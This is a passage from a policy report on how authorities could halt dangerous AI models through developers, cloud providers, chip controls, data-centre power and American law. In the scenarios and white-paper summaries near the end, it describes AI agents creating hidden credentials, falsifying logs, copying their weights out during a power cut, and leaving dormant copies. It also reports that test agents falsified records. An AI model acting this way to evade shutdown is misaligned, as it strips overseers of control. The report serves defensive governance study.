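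Automatic stops are probably least disruptive during internal tests, because hospitals and banks don't yet depend on the model. For a model in wide public use, an authority might automate only narrower measures, such as suspending one account or cutting off an agent's network access, and have officials decide by a short deadline whether to shut the model down completely.

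## Moving a model between data centres, and what cloud providers can stop

A reactor has to stay at the site named in its licence, but an AI model can run on any set of compatible chips with enough memory. Chips in another data centre can load the same weights and give practically the same answers. Computing power is therefore fungible, meaning that one unit can replace another.

Chip compatibility limits where a model can be moved. Software written for Nvidia's chips doesn't run unchanged on chips designed by Google or Amazon, and adapting a large model to a different make takes skilled work. But a developer that sells its model through several cloud companies may have already done that work, and someone with a stolen copy can look for more chips of the make it already runs on.

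Large services routinely move work between sites. The developer keeps the weights loaded in several regions, and a program called a load balancer sends each request to a site with spare capacity. The load balancer also checks every few seconds that each site still responds, and if one doesn't, perhaps because of a fire or a power cut, it sends that site's requests to the others. Engineers call this failover, and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists it among the ordinary precautions that cloud customers can take against disasters.

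An order that closed one data centre would set off the same process. Suppose a service runs on four equal sites, each at 70% of capacity. If an authority closes one, the other three take over its work and run at about 93%, and users may notice only slightly slower answers. An effective order therefore has to cover the model wherever it runs. The US government's letter to Anthropic in June did this by naming two models rather than a building.

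### How many chips a copy needs

The trillion-parameter model in the copying example takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A server with eight 192 GB chips has 1,536 GB of memory, enough to hold the weights and leave 536 GB for the text that the model is working on. At two bytes per parameter the model would need two such servers, and at half a byte it would fit on three chips.

Serving many users takes more hardware. Suppose one server can produce 5,000 tokens a second in total, and an agent uses 50 tokens a second while it works. One server can then run 100 agents at once.

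| Use of the model | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, up to 100 agents | 1 | 8 |
| 1,200 agents at once | 12 | 96 |
| 10,000 agents at once | 100 | 800 |
| Public service, a million tokens a second | 200 | 1,600 |

Real servers may be several times faster or slower, depending on the model and on how much text each agent keeps in memory. Even so, a public service needs far more hardware than a single copy. At $4 per chip per hour, one server costs about $280,000 a year to rent, which a small business or a criminal group could afford. The public service would cost $56 million a year, and few companies have 1,600 suitable chips to spare at short notice.

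A single copy is therefore easy to move and hide, but large-scale operation is not. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) similarly argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that publishing a model's weights doesn't let everyone use them at scale, because that still takes specialised chips that most people can't afford and that are mostly in large clusters.

However, a developer with contracts at several cloud companies can move even a very large service quickly, because it already has the chips. It can't do so secretly, since everyone knows who it is. A harmful operation also may not need to be very large. About 1,200 agents used the message board in OpenAI's July test, and on these assumptions they would have needed 96 chips, less than a thousandth of the chips in a data centre with 100,000. An operation of that size could do serious harm and still be fairly easy to hide among a cloud company's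 other customers.

### Training at several sites at once

Training is harder to spread across data centres, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. In the most common way of doing it, called data parallelism, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the text. The sites then combine their changes so that all the copies match again. Traditional training combines changes after every step, over very fast connections inside one building.

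If a model has 10 billion parameters and sites exchange two bytes of changes for each, every exchange involves 20 GB, which takes 160 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. If the sites did this after every 10-second training step, their chips would be idle about 94% of the time. Newer methods let each site train alone for much longer between exchanges. INTELLECT-1, a model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, according to Kryś and colleagues. At that interval, the same 160-second exchange would leave the chips idle about 7% of the time.

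These methods often reduce the communication up to 500-fold. By mid-2025, Prime Intellect and another startup, Nous Research, had used them to train models of around 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. The models scored worse on standard tests than others of similar size. It isn't clear how much of this was due to the methods, because the startups were mainly trying to show that such training could work. A later model, INTELLECT-2, seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, although this too may have had other causes.

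A model with 10 billion parameters is a hundredth the size of the trillion-parameter model in the example above. If the larger model also learns from ten times as much text, training it takes about 1,000 times as much computation. Later projects may well have gone beyond 10 billion, but *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey from October, still describes serious obstacles to training over the public internet. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that networks of small participants could train capable models if training can be divided into pieces that suit consumer computers, but it is still far from certain that it can be.

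Large companies have got much further, because they can connect their own data centres with fast private lines. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has said how far apart the data centres were. Companies do this mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place.

This arrangement would let a developer get around an order against one site, because each site has the whole model. If an authority closes one of three equal sites, the developer loses only that site's work since the last exchange, and the rest of the run takes about 50% longer. An order to the developer would still stop all three sites, because one company coordinates them.

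Shutdown orders would be harder to enforce against what Kryś and colleagues call decentralised training, in which volunteers or small companies contribute chips and no central organisation is in charge. If one participant drops out, the others reorganise and continue. An authority would have to send its order to the participants themselves, who might be in dozens of countries. Participants could eventually run models this way as well as train them. As of mid-2025 no project had become fully decentralised, although some aimed to. If a startup with investors and an office runs the project, an authority can still order it to act.

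Volunteers can assemble a lot of hardware. The medical research project Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. But its work was far easier to split into pieces than AI training is, so that number is weak evidence of how large a model volunteers could train.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to grow, authorities could within a decade lose the ability to detect the largest training runs by their physical traces. This is possible, but the new methods reduce communication between chips while leaving the number of chips about the same. Training a leading model would still take tens of thousands of chips, which somebody would have to own or rent. The methods may be used sooner to further train existing models. Kryś and colleagues expect this later stage of training to suit scattered chips particularly well, so people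 with an open-weight model could make it more capable without a large data centre.

### What a cloud provider can do

Since most people who want many chips have to rent them, the companies that rent them out could help carry out a shutdown. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea in detail and compares cloud providers with banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records, and refuse or report certain transactions.

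Before renting out a large cluster, a provider would check the customer's identity. Providers already collect names, payment details and internet addresses, but customers can fake many of these. Heim and colleagues suggest deeper checks on the few customers who want enough chips to train a leading model. Banks already make such checks on risky clients, for example by finding out who ultimately owns a company.

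The provider also needs records of how many chips each customer used and for how long, if only to send a bill, and customers can hardly falsify these. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the time gives an upper limit on how much computation the customer can have done. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each can do 2,250 trillion operations a second:

10,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.75 × 10²⁶ operations

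That is above 10²⁶, the level at which developers had to report a training run under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked. A customer with a single eight-chip server could do at most about 1.4 × 10²³ in the same time, or a seven-hundredth of the reporting level. The records would therefore reveal a large training run but not somebody running one copy of a finished model.

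Providers can also guess what kind of work a customer is doing from the power the chips draw and the traffic between them. Training keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate and sends little to the internet, whereas serving a model to users sends out a constant stream of answers. In one experiment, software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that the experiment's researchers mostly produced the test data themselves, and that a 5% error rate may still be too high if each error could lead to a report to the government.

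A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account when an authority wants that customer stopped. Heim and colleagues rate this as "highly feasible", since providers control the machines and already suspend customers who break their rules. Providers can also end a single job or reduce the number of chips a customer can use. But stopping a particular model, whoever is running it, was "currently not possible" in 2024 unless the provider looked at the customer's code or data. So an order to stop a model has to name the accounts running it, and someone has to identify them first.

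If the customer uses several providers, the orders should also take effect at the same moment. Otherwise, a customer who loses one account has time to copy the weights to another provider, since a terabyte takes only minutes or hours to send. It would help if each provider blocked outgoing traffic and froze the stored files before switching off the chips. Freezing the files rather than deleting them would also preserve evidence.

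If a developer were less cooperative than Anthropic was in June, officials would need their own list of its cloud providers. Heim and colleagues propose the kind of records that would supply this list.

Providers could also help to verify a shutdown. A cloud company can check whether a customer's chips are idle or have been reassigned to another customer. Its account is better evidence than the developer's word, though it is less independent when the provider has invested in the developer, as Amazon has in Anthropic.

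### American rules on cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) compared this with checks that other industries already make. According to BIS, the rule would also have let the department restrict malicious users' access to American cloud services. Providers would have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

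The proposal (Justia, 2024) relied partly on a law about international economic emergencies and would have had providers identify only foreign customers, so an American using an American provider would have faced no new check. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal did not account for how little some providers can find out about their users.

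As of March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed and not enacted. State laws don't fill the gap. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's S.B. 1047 would have put duties on cloud providers, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Later laws in California and New York bind only developers.

A different rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, covers data centres outside the United States that rent computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to such a data centre if it gives these companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A licence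 may also be needed after delivery, if the data centre starts serving these companies with chips it already has.

The number of units a chip counts for is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that does 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, about the speed of Nvidia's B200, counts as 36,000 units. Twelve million units is therefore about 333 chips, or 42 eight-chip servers. On the earlier assumptions, these could run more than 4,000 agents. If a data centre had no other customers of this kind, a Chinese company could rent enough chips there to run the 1,200 agents of OpenAI's July test and use less than a third of the limit.

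Work can move between buildings, so the rule sensibly counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A service needs roughly the same things for failover, so a company can't stay under the limit by splitting its chips between two sites if it still runs them as one.

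Suppliers must also check a data centre's customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The checks can extend to a customer's own customers, for example when a company outside China rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

None of this creates a general duty to identify cloud customers, and it would be a slow way to stop a dangerous model. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent Chinese companies from getting around existing limits on buying American chips. The rule also formally removed an earlier, never enforced control on exporting the weights of advanced models. That control might have given officials a legal reason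 to object when a developer moved a model abroad.

### Customers and sites outside the system

The argument that cloud providers can enforce a shutdown is weakest where there is no separate provider, as when Google trains and serves models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to companies that supply themselves, which is reasonable, but such a company would have to report its own violations. An authority can still order the company to stop, since it is easy to find. A small group that buys one server and puts it in an office is a harder case, because it has no provider. *AI Governance Day*, a report from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, makes this point about small models that run on widely available hardware. A trillion-parameter model needs an expensive server, but a smaller model with the same dangerous skill might not.

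Renters can also go abroad, and there is good evidence that they do. After the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies, which couldn't lawfully buy the chips but, it appeared, could lawfully rent them abroad. BIS now says that a rule from October 2023 already prohibited these rentals, though Morrison Foerster considers that contestable. Either way, the rentals went on for years before the government wrote an explicit rule against them.

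A shutdown order could meet the same difficulty. It would probably reach an American cloud company's foreign data centres, as one did in June, when Amazon withdrew Fable 5 in every region. It would not directly bind a Malaysian company, so the United States would have to ask Malaysia's government for help or threaten the company's supply of chips. Heim and colleagues therefore consider adoption by many countries essential, because otherwise the customers that most need watching have a reason to move to countries that don't watch them. Small providers cause a milder version of the problem at home, since they may have fewer staff to check customers and need the money more.

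A cloud provider that rents chips to a reseller may not know who uses them. Suppose the reseller divides 1,000 chips among 50 customers, and the provider needs to stop one of them. If the reseller is slow to answer, the provider can either wait or close the whole account, which would cut off 49 customers who have done nothing wrong. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers to the information they now need about their customers' customers. Suppliers can add that right to new contracts, so this problem is probably easier to fix than most.

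Identity checks also fail when someone takes over an account that has already passed them, such as a university's cloud account. A single eight-chip server costs $768 a day at $4 per chip per hour, and the university might not notice until the bill arrives. The provider can close the account within minutes of learning about the theft, but a thief who has kept a copy of the weights elsewhere can start again with another account. Anthropic says Chinese competitors used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, which suggests that a determined organisation can obtain plenty of accounts.

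Cloud providers deliberately don't look at what their customers run, and this is the hardest gap to close. Hospitals and banks rent computing power partly because providers encrypt their data and promise to keep it confidential. *Compute Monitoring*, a law journal article, notes that governments could still require providers to inspect and disclose more than how much computing a customer uses. That would make a banned model easier to find, but it would also let officials read many files that have nothing to do with AI.

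Special hardware might eventually reduce this conflict. In confidential computing, a protected part of the chip runs the customer's program and can issue a proof of what it ran, without revealing the data. A customer could use this to show that it was not running the banned model. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that this still needed technical development. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives its highest readiness rating to controls on a whole data centre, such as limits on the connections between chips, and its lowest to software that monitors what the chips are doing.

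Customers can also disguise their work. A customer training a large model could split the run among several providers, so that each sees only a modest job. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a report. The providers might notice that the machines regularly exchange data, but only if they compared records, and the customer could vary the timing of the exchanges. Someone serving a banned open-weight model would hardly need a disguise, because from outside the service would look like thousands of lawful businesses serving permitted models. If officials knew which provider the model was running on but not which account, they could still order the provider to cut off every customer with a similar pattern of use, including any hospitals among them.

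## Cutting off chips, buildings or electricity

If no company can or will switch a model off, an authority may try to take away the hardware that runs it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for governing AI through hardware. It gives four reasons why compute is easier to control than the data and algorithms that developers also need. Large amounts of compute are detectable because thousands of chips need a big building and a lot of electricity. Compute is excludable because a supplier can refuse to sell someone chips, whereas it is hard to stop people from sharing a file. It is also quantifiable, because officials can count chips and work out how much computing they can do, and very few companies supply it.

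Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, for Nvidia and most of its competitors. Three companies make almost all the fast memory these chips need, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

These measures work best for large amounts of hardware. An eight-chip server is easy to overlook, and refusing to sell new chips doesn't take away the ones its owner already has.

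### How quickly a ban on new chips would work

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* cites a forecast from 2025 that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had been doubling about every seven months, which is nearly the same rate. Suppose this growth would have continued, but every chip factory stops on the same day. After t years, the world has less computing power than it would otherwise have had, and the reduction is

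1 − 10^(−t/2)

| Time since the ban | Reduction in computing power |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.3% |
| 1 month | 9% |
| 6 months | 44% |
| 2 years | 90% |

A ban on new chips would seriously disrupt a company that planned to train a much larger model in two years, but it would not affect someone running a dangerous copy today. An order that has to work within hours must therefore affect chips that are already installed, and the authority has to know where they are.

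### Chips that have left the records

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers still brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company.

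A trillion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes. Eight H100s, a common Nvidia chip of that period, together have 640 gigabytes of memory, so 140,000 of them could run 17,500 copies of the model. That many chips is a small share of the world's AI hardware but far more than a dangerous operation would need.

International inspectors keep accounts of the uranium in most countries' civilian reactors and verify those accounts with seals, cameras and visits. AI chips have no comparable system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a worldwide registry that would follow chips and their main components from the factory to the user. Starting one for new chips should be fairly easy because few factories make them. Finding chips already sold, resold or smuggled would take much longer.

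### Controls inside the chip

Engineers could also make chips that reveal where they are. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes a method in which a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 km there and back, so the chip is within 750 km of the server. If the owner claims a chip is in Singapore but it is really in Beijing, some 4,500 km away, a server in Singapore could not receive its reply in less than 30 milliseconds.

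A slow reply to a location check doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy, and an owner can avoid the check by disconnecting the chip. The check is accurate to several hundred kilometres, which is enough to reveal smuggling but not for police to find the right building. It also doesn't show what the chip is running.

A stronger control would let an authority stop the chip. *Toward a Global Regime* describes offline licensing, in which a chip runs at full speed only while it has a valid licence, a signed code that covers a certain period or amount of work. The authority stops the chip by refusing to renew the licence, which works even if the chip has no internet connection.

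The length of a chip's licence determines how quickly an authority can stop it. If licences last a month, a chip will run for another two weeks on average after the authority decides to stop it. Hourly licences would be fast enough for most emergencies, but an hour-long outage of the licensing service would then stop every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals.

Other proposals would mainly restrict training. A limit on how many chips can work together would prevent a training run on 100,000 chips, but an eight-chip server could still run a finished model.

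*Technical Requirements*, by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI, gives these preliminary ratings from July 2025:

| Control | Technical readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres | High |
| Limits and off switches at the level of a data centre | High |
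| Gathering chips in a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Location checks inside the chip | Low |
| Limits on use inside the chip | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting personal computers | Low |

"High" means that no technological obstacle remains, and "low" means that no working prototype exists. The rating for location checks may already be out of date, because by December 2025 Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its replies. However, an owner who wants to hide a chip's location can decline to install it.

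Nvidia opposes remote off switches, and wrote in August 2025 that building them into chips would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. The company had a commercial reason to reassure customers, because Chinese officials had just questioned it about alleged back doors in a chip it sold in China, but the objection is sound. Anyone who stole the key for such a system could stop hospitals, banks and power companies at once, so the designers would have to protect that key at least as well as developers protect model weights.

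The law is also at an early stage. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require location verification on advanced chips that American companies export. It wouldn't itself require an off switch, and it wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States.

Even a perfectly designed off switch would take time to spread. If every new chip had one from today, the calculation used for the chip ban implies that 90% of the world's AI computing power would have an off switch in two years. The remaining 10% would equal all the AI computing power in the world today, minus any chips that had worn out.

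### What a worldwide halt would need

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish a "Halt" from an "Off Switch". A Halt is a global moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced AI systems. An Off Switch is the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments impose a Halt when they wanted one. Barnett and Scher think a Halt might have to last for decades because they expect advanced AI to cause human extinction by default, which many researchers dispute. Their case for an Off Switch is easier to accept, because a government that doubts the danger might still want to be able to respond if its doubts turned out to be wrong.

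For a cutoff to work, governments would have to agree on the risks, find and monitor the chips, protect model weights and techniques from theft, and decide in advance how to respond to an emergency. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, including how officials could check that known chips aren't secretly being used to break the agreement.

*Technical Requirements* compares several plans for shutting down AI. In one, governments act only after AI has caused serious harm. They would first deal with the emergency, then either switch off the chips or permit only work they can verify. They would also have to restrict research into better algorithms. Personal computers would be exempt unless dangerous models had already spread to them or had become very cheap to run.

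A second plan is to stop making new AI chips. Its great advantage is that rival countries can easily check compliance, since chip factories are large and satellites can show whether they are operating. According to the paper, an early moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips. This seems optimistic if algorithms keep improving as quickly as they have, and the delay would be even shorter if a dangerous model already existed.

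Either plan could make later shutdown orders much easier to enforce, since officials would know where most chips were. But most of the plans in the paper depend on some technology that doesn't work yet. MIRI's researchers want international tracking of chips to begin soon because each year's sales will make it harder.

### Six rungs

In October 2026, Colgan and other political scientists at Brown University and elsewhere published a detailed study of how American officials could use existing infrastructure to respond to an out-of-control AI system. They rank the possible responses, starting with the most precise and least costly.

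| Rung | Response | Who would act | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody watches carefully |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
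| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, data-centre operator | Officials miss one connection, or lack a suitable legal power |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

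Colgan and colleagues see early signs of trouble on the first two rungs, because agents in tests have used credentials that their operators didn't know about. They recommend considering the sixth rung only when the others have failed. The others could fail because the developer refuses to act or can't, because the system has turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it, or because people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

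A capable system might cause several of these failures deliberately, by deceiving the people in charge or falsifying the records they rely on. The evidence is limited so far. Some agents in OpenAI's July test falsified records, but only on a small scale.

There is more evidence that people are reluctant to shut AI down. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, argues that a data centre is hard to unplug because companies don't want to lose income, and that they have found reasons to dismiss earlier warnings. In June 2026 Anthropic did turn off models that brought in part of its income, though it had left them running when officials first asked.

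The white paper excludes misuse by a human operator and ordinary faults, since in those cases an authority can order the owner to act. It also excludes agents that can move elsewhere faster than officials can act, although Colgan and colleagues say some agents already seem able to move to almost any device. This is probably truer of the small program around a model than of the model itself. If the agent's program moves to a laptop but still sends its requests to a hosted model, the developer can stop it by refusing the requests. If a trillion-parameter model has to move as well, the agent needs to find another server full of AI chips.

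### The firm that sees nothing wrong

The paper's example is a mid-sized firm that uses a licensed model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies rent space and electricity for their own computers. The example is deliberately less dramatic than a threat to civilisation, in which officials might ignore the law.

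Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates extra credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of them and revoking the known ones won't be enough. It starts to extract payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders can respond. The firm notices nothing because the agent gives it falsified logs. The developer can't help because it controls neither the agent nor the servers.

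The data centre's operator could be more useful for cutting off electricity than the developer, the regulator or the electricity company. The circuit breakers for a tenant's equipment normally come after both the grid and backup supplies, so opening them cuts off both, and other tenants can keep working. Many computer rooms also have an emergency power-off control for use in a fire. None of this requires new technology, but somebody has to be in the building, know which racks to disconnect and be willing to do it.

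If the operator refuses a shutdown order, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to enforce it is through a court. They call disconnection from the grid a weak backstop at best.

### What American law allows

The white paper concludes that if the United States had to cut the electricity to an escaped AI system tomorrow to stop it, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the people who wrote the grid's rules never expected officials to have to disconnect an industrial site suddenly because of what a computer there was doing to people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the agent could have copied itself to another site.

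Utilities can cut off customers. The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) notes that grid operators order them to do so as a last resort when demand threatens to exceed supply. These powers exist to keep the grid in balance. The energy secretary's main emergency power, in section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, is likewise meant to get electricity to where people need it. It allows orders to connect facilities and to generate and deliver power.

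Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reports that in July the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to switch from the grid to their backup generators, which left more grid power for residents' air conditioning. The computers were supposed to keep running.

Colgan and colleagues claim only that officials couldn't act swiftly "within the law", and officials don't always wait until they are sure an order is legal. Hesse's order to shut down Biblis was unlawful, but the reactor stayed off. Anthropic obeyed a legally doubtful order within hours. A utility might do the same if the White House telephoned, since losing one customer for a few days would cost it little. But it might also worry about lawsuits from the other tenants of a colocation building, and its lawyers would probably want a written order that cited its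 legal authority. They would hesitate in the scenario because, although the harm is serious, nobody outside the affected organisations can see an emergency.

The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. Legal and institutional uncertainty contributes to several of the difficulties. Two others are physical, because officials may not be able to find the computers running the agent, and the building may have its own electricity.

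### Two days of diesel

Data centres have batteries that take over instantly when grid power fails, and diesel generators that start within about a minute. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this equipment kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Two events in northern Virginia fit that description.

In July 2024 a fault on a high-voltage line there disturbed the voltage, and dozens of data centres disconnected themselves to protect their chips and cooling systems, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025) puts the number at 60, out of more than 200 in the area. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog, puts it at roughly 70 and adds that about 40 disconnected in February 2025 after another line fault. Their computers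 kept working. Operators design many data centres to switch to local generators at the slightest sign of trouble, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid. Carrier Management (2025) reports that this worries the people running the grid.

If a government ordered a data centre's electricity cut off, the site's backup generators would start, just as they would if a storm cut the power. A 30 MW site with enough diesel for 48 hours would hold about 390,000 litres, at about 270 litres per megawatt-hour. Officials could block further fuel deliveries, but the site could still run for two days. Copying a terabyte at 1 gigabit per second takes 2.2 hours, so an AI agent with access to its own weights could send out 21 copies in that time if the weights took up one terabyte.

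The fuel would last much longer if the agent could switch off everything except one server and its cooling. An eight-chip server and its cooling use perhaps 18 kilowatts. Two days of fuel for the whole site could supply them for about nine years if the generators ran efficiently at such a low load. Large generators don't, so the fuel would run out sooner.

Officials who plan to cut the power would therefore do better to disconnect the network first. The agent then couldn't send itself elsewhere or continue its attacks, and how long the generators ran would matter much less. But disconnecting the network is the fifth rung, where one overlooked connection can defeat the order.

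Some newer data centres hardly need the grid. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that AI companies are installing gas turbines on site because utilities can't supply them fast enough, and that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in such equipment. To cut off one of these sites, an authority would have to deal with a gas pipeline company, and possibly a utility too.

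Switching off a data centre is physically much safer than cutting off a reactor's electricity, because chips cool by themselves within minutes. The main physical risk is to the grid.

When the 60 data centres disconnected from the grid in 2024, the power stations supplying them were suddenly producing too much, and the grid operator PJM had to reduce their output quickly. PJM coped because each of the Virginia events involved less than 2,000 MW. Its senior vice-president for operations, Mike Bryson, told The Wall Street Journal that he worried about losing 3,000 or 5,000 MW at once. Shutting down one data centre would remove far less than that, but shutting down every large site running a popular model might reach that level. Officials would therefore have to warn the grid operator and stop the sites in turn, which would take more time.

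Grid operators are seeking rules that would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances and disclose more about how they use electricity. If regulators adopt the rules, officials will at least know more about the large sites before an emergency.

### When the system has spread everywhere

In 2025, Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, examined what governments could do about an AI system that was already running on computers all over the world. The three options, all last resorts, were disabling electronics over wide areas with electromagnetic pulses, shutting down the internet, and releasing a specialised AI to hunt the other one.

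None of these options looks good. The first two would severely disrupt essential services and still probably miss part of the system, because the internet has many routes and spans many countries. An AI that hunts the system down would be more selective, but nobody has shown that it would work against a sophisticated opponent, and people might lose control of it too. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against a system that has spread worldwide.

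According to *Technical Requirements*, shutting down AI systems confined to data centres is technically fairly straightforward, but it is unclear whether anyone could shut down a system spread across personal computers, because finding all the copies might be effectively impossible.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes matching the response to the danger. For accidents, such as automated systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that are easy to reset, which he compares to a reactor scram. For an AI system that is deliberately resisting, he proposes escalating measures, with people authorising each step. The first steps are monitoring more closely and isolating particular computers. The next are shutting down networks and denying the system compute, and the last is shutting down critical infrastructure,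 including electricity.

Cutting off electricity could kill many people who depend on it for medical equipment, food or medicines, and Gruetzemacher would accept that only to prevent an existential catastrophe. He also warns against turning the power back on too soon. An AI system that resists shutdown may have left dormant copies on other devices, and these would restore the system once the power returned. Officials would have to find and remove the copies during the blackout, when many of their tools wouldn't work.

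He therefore recommends spending money in advance on food supplies, medicines and spare electricity. Leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know the public can survive it. The NRC's hesitation over Davis-Besse suggests that this is also true of much smaller shutdowns.

### Large sites, small sites and foreign sites

For large training runs, AI's dependence on hardware makes the comparison with a reactor quite a good one. A cluster of 100,000 chips uses about 225 MW on the assumptions above, roughly as much as a small city. Its owner needs a grid connection or a row of turbines, building permits and hundreds of employees, and an authority can learn all this years in advance. If the authority can send someone to the building with a valid order, the operator can stop the computers in minutes and an inspector can check that they are off.

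Axios points out that the strongest AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. This makes shutting down a large public service more work, but still possible, because the company that runs it has a list of the sites it runs on.

The argument from hardware fails for small sites. The 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July test would have needed about 12 servers. With cooling, these use a little over 200 kilowatts, about as much as a large supermarket, so a utility would see nothing unusual in the bill. The servers could also be among thousands of others in a colocation building. The operator could easily disconnect them once investigators had traced an attack to those racks, so most of the difficulty is in finding the servers.

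American officials may be unable to shut down even a large data centre in another country. They can see a huge one in satellite pictures, but they can't send an inspector to cut the power, and restricting its supply of new chips takes months to work.

Barnett and Scher consider a world in which countries instead restrain each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. This would work only if each country could see what its rivals were doing and damage their projects, which is plausible while the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips in one place. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in such a world as high.

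## Writing shutdown powers into law

A legislature can decide which companies have to obey a shutdown order, how much evidence officials need before they issue one, and what the companies must have ready beforehand. Legislation doesn't change how quickly a terabyte of data can be copied or which data centres are in other countries.

### What American officials can use already

Perez found that no American law specific to AI lets officials halt a running system, so they have to use general laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The export rules behind the Fable 5 order are poorly suited to halting a system, because a developer that verified its users' nationality could have obeyed the order and kept serving its American customers.

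The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions with foreign parties during a declared emergency. But it exempts "informational materials", and a developer would surely argue that a model's answers qualify. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities, but only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one.

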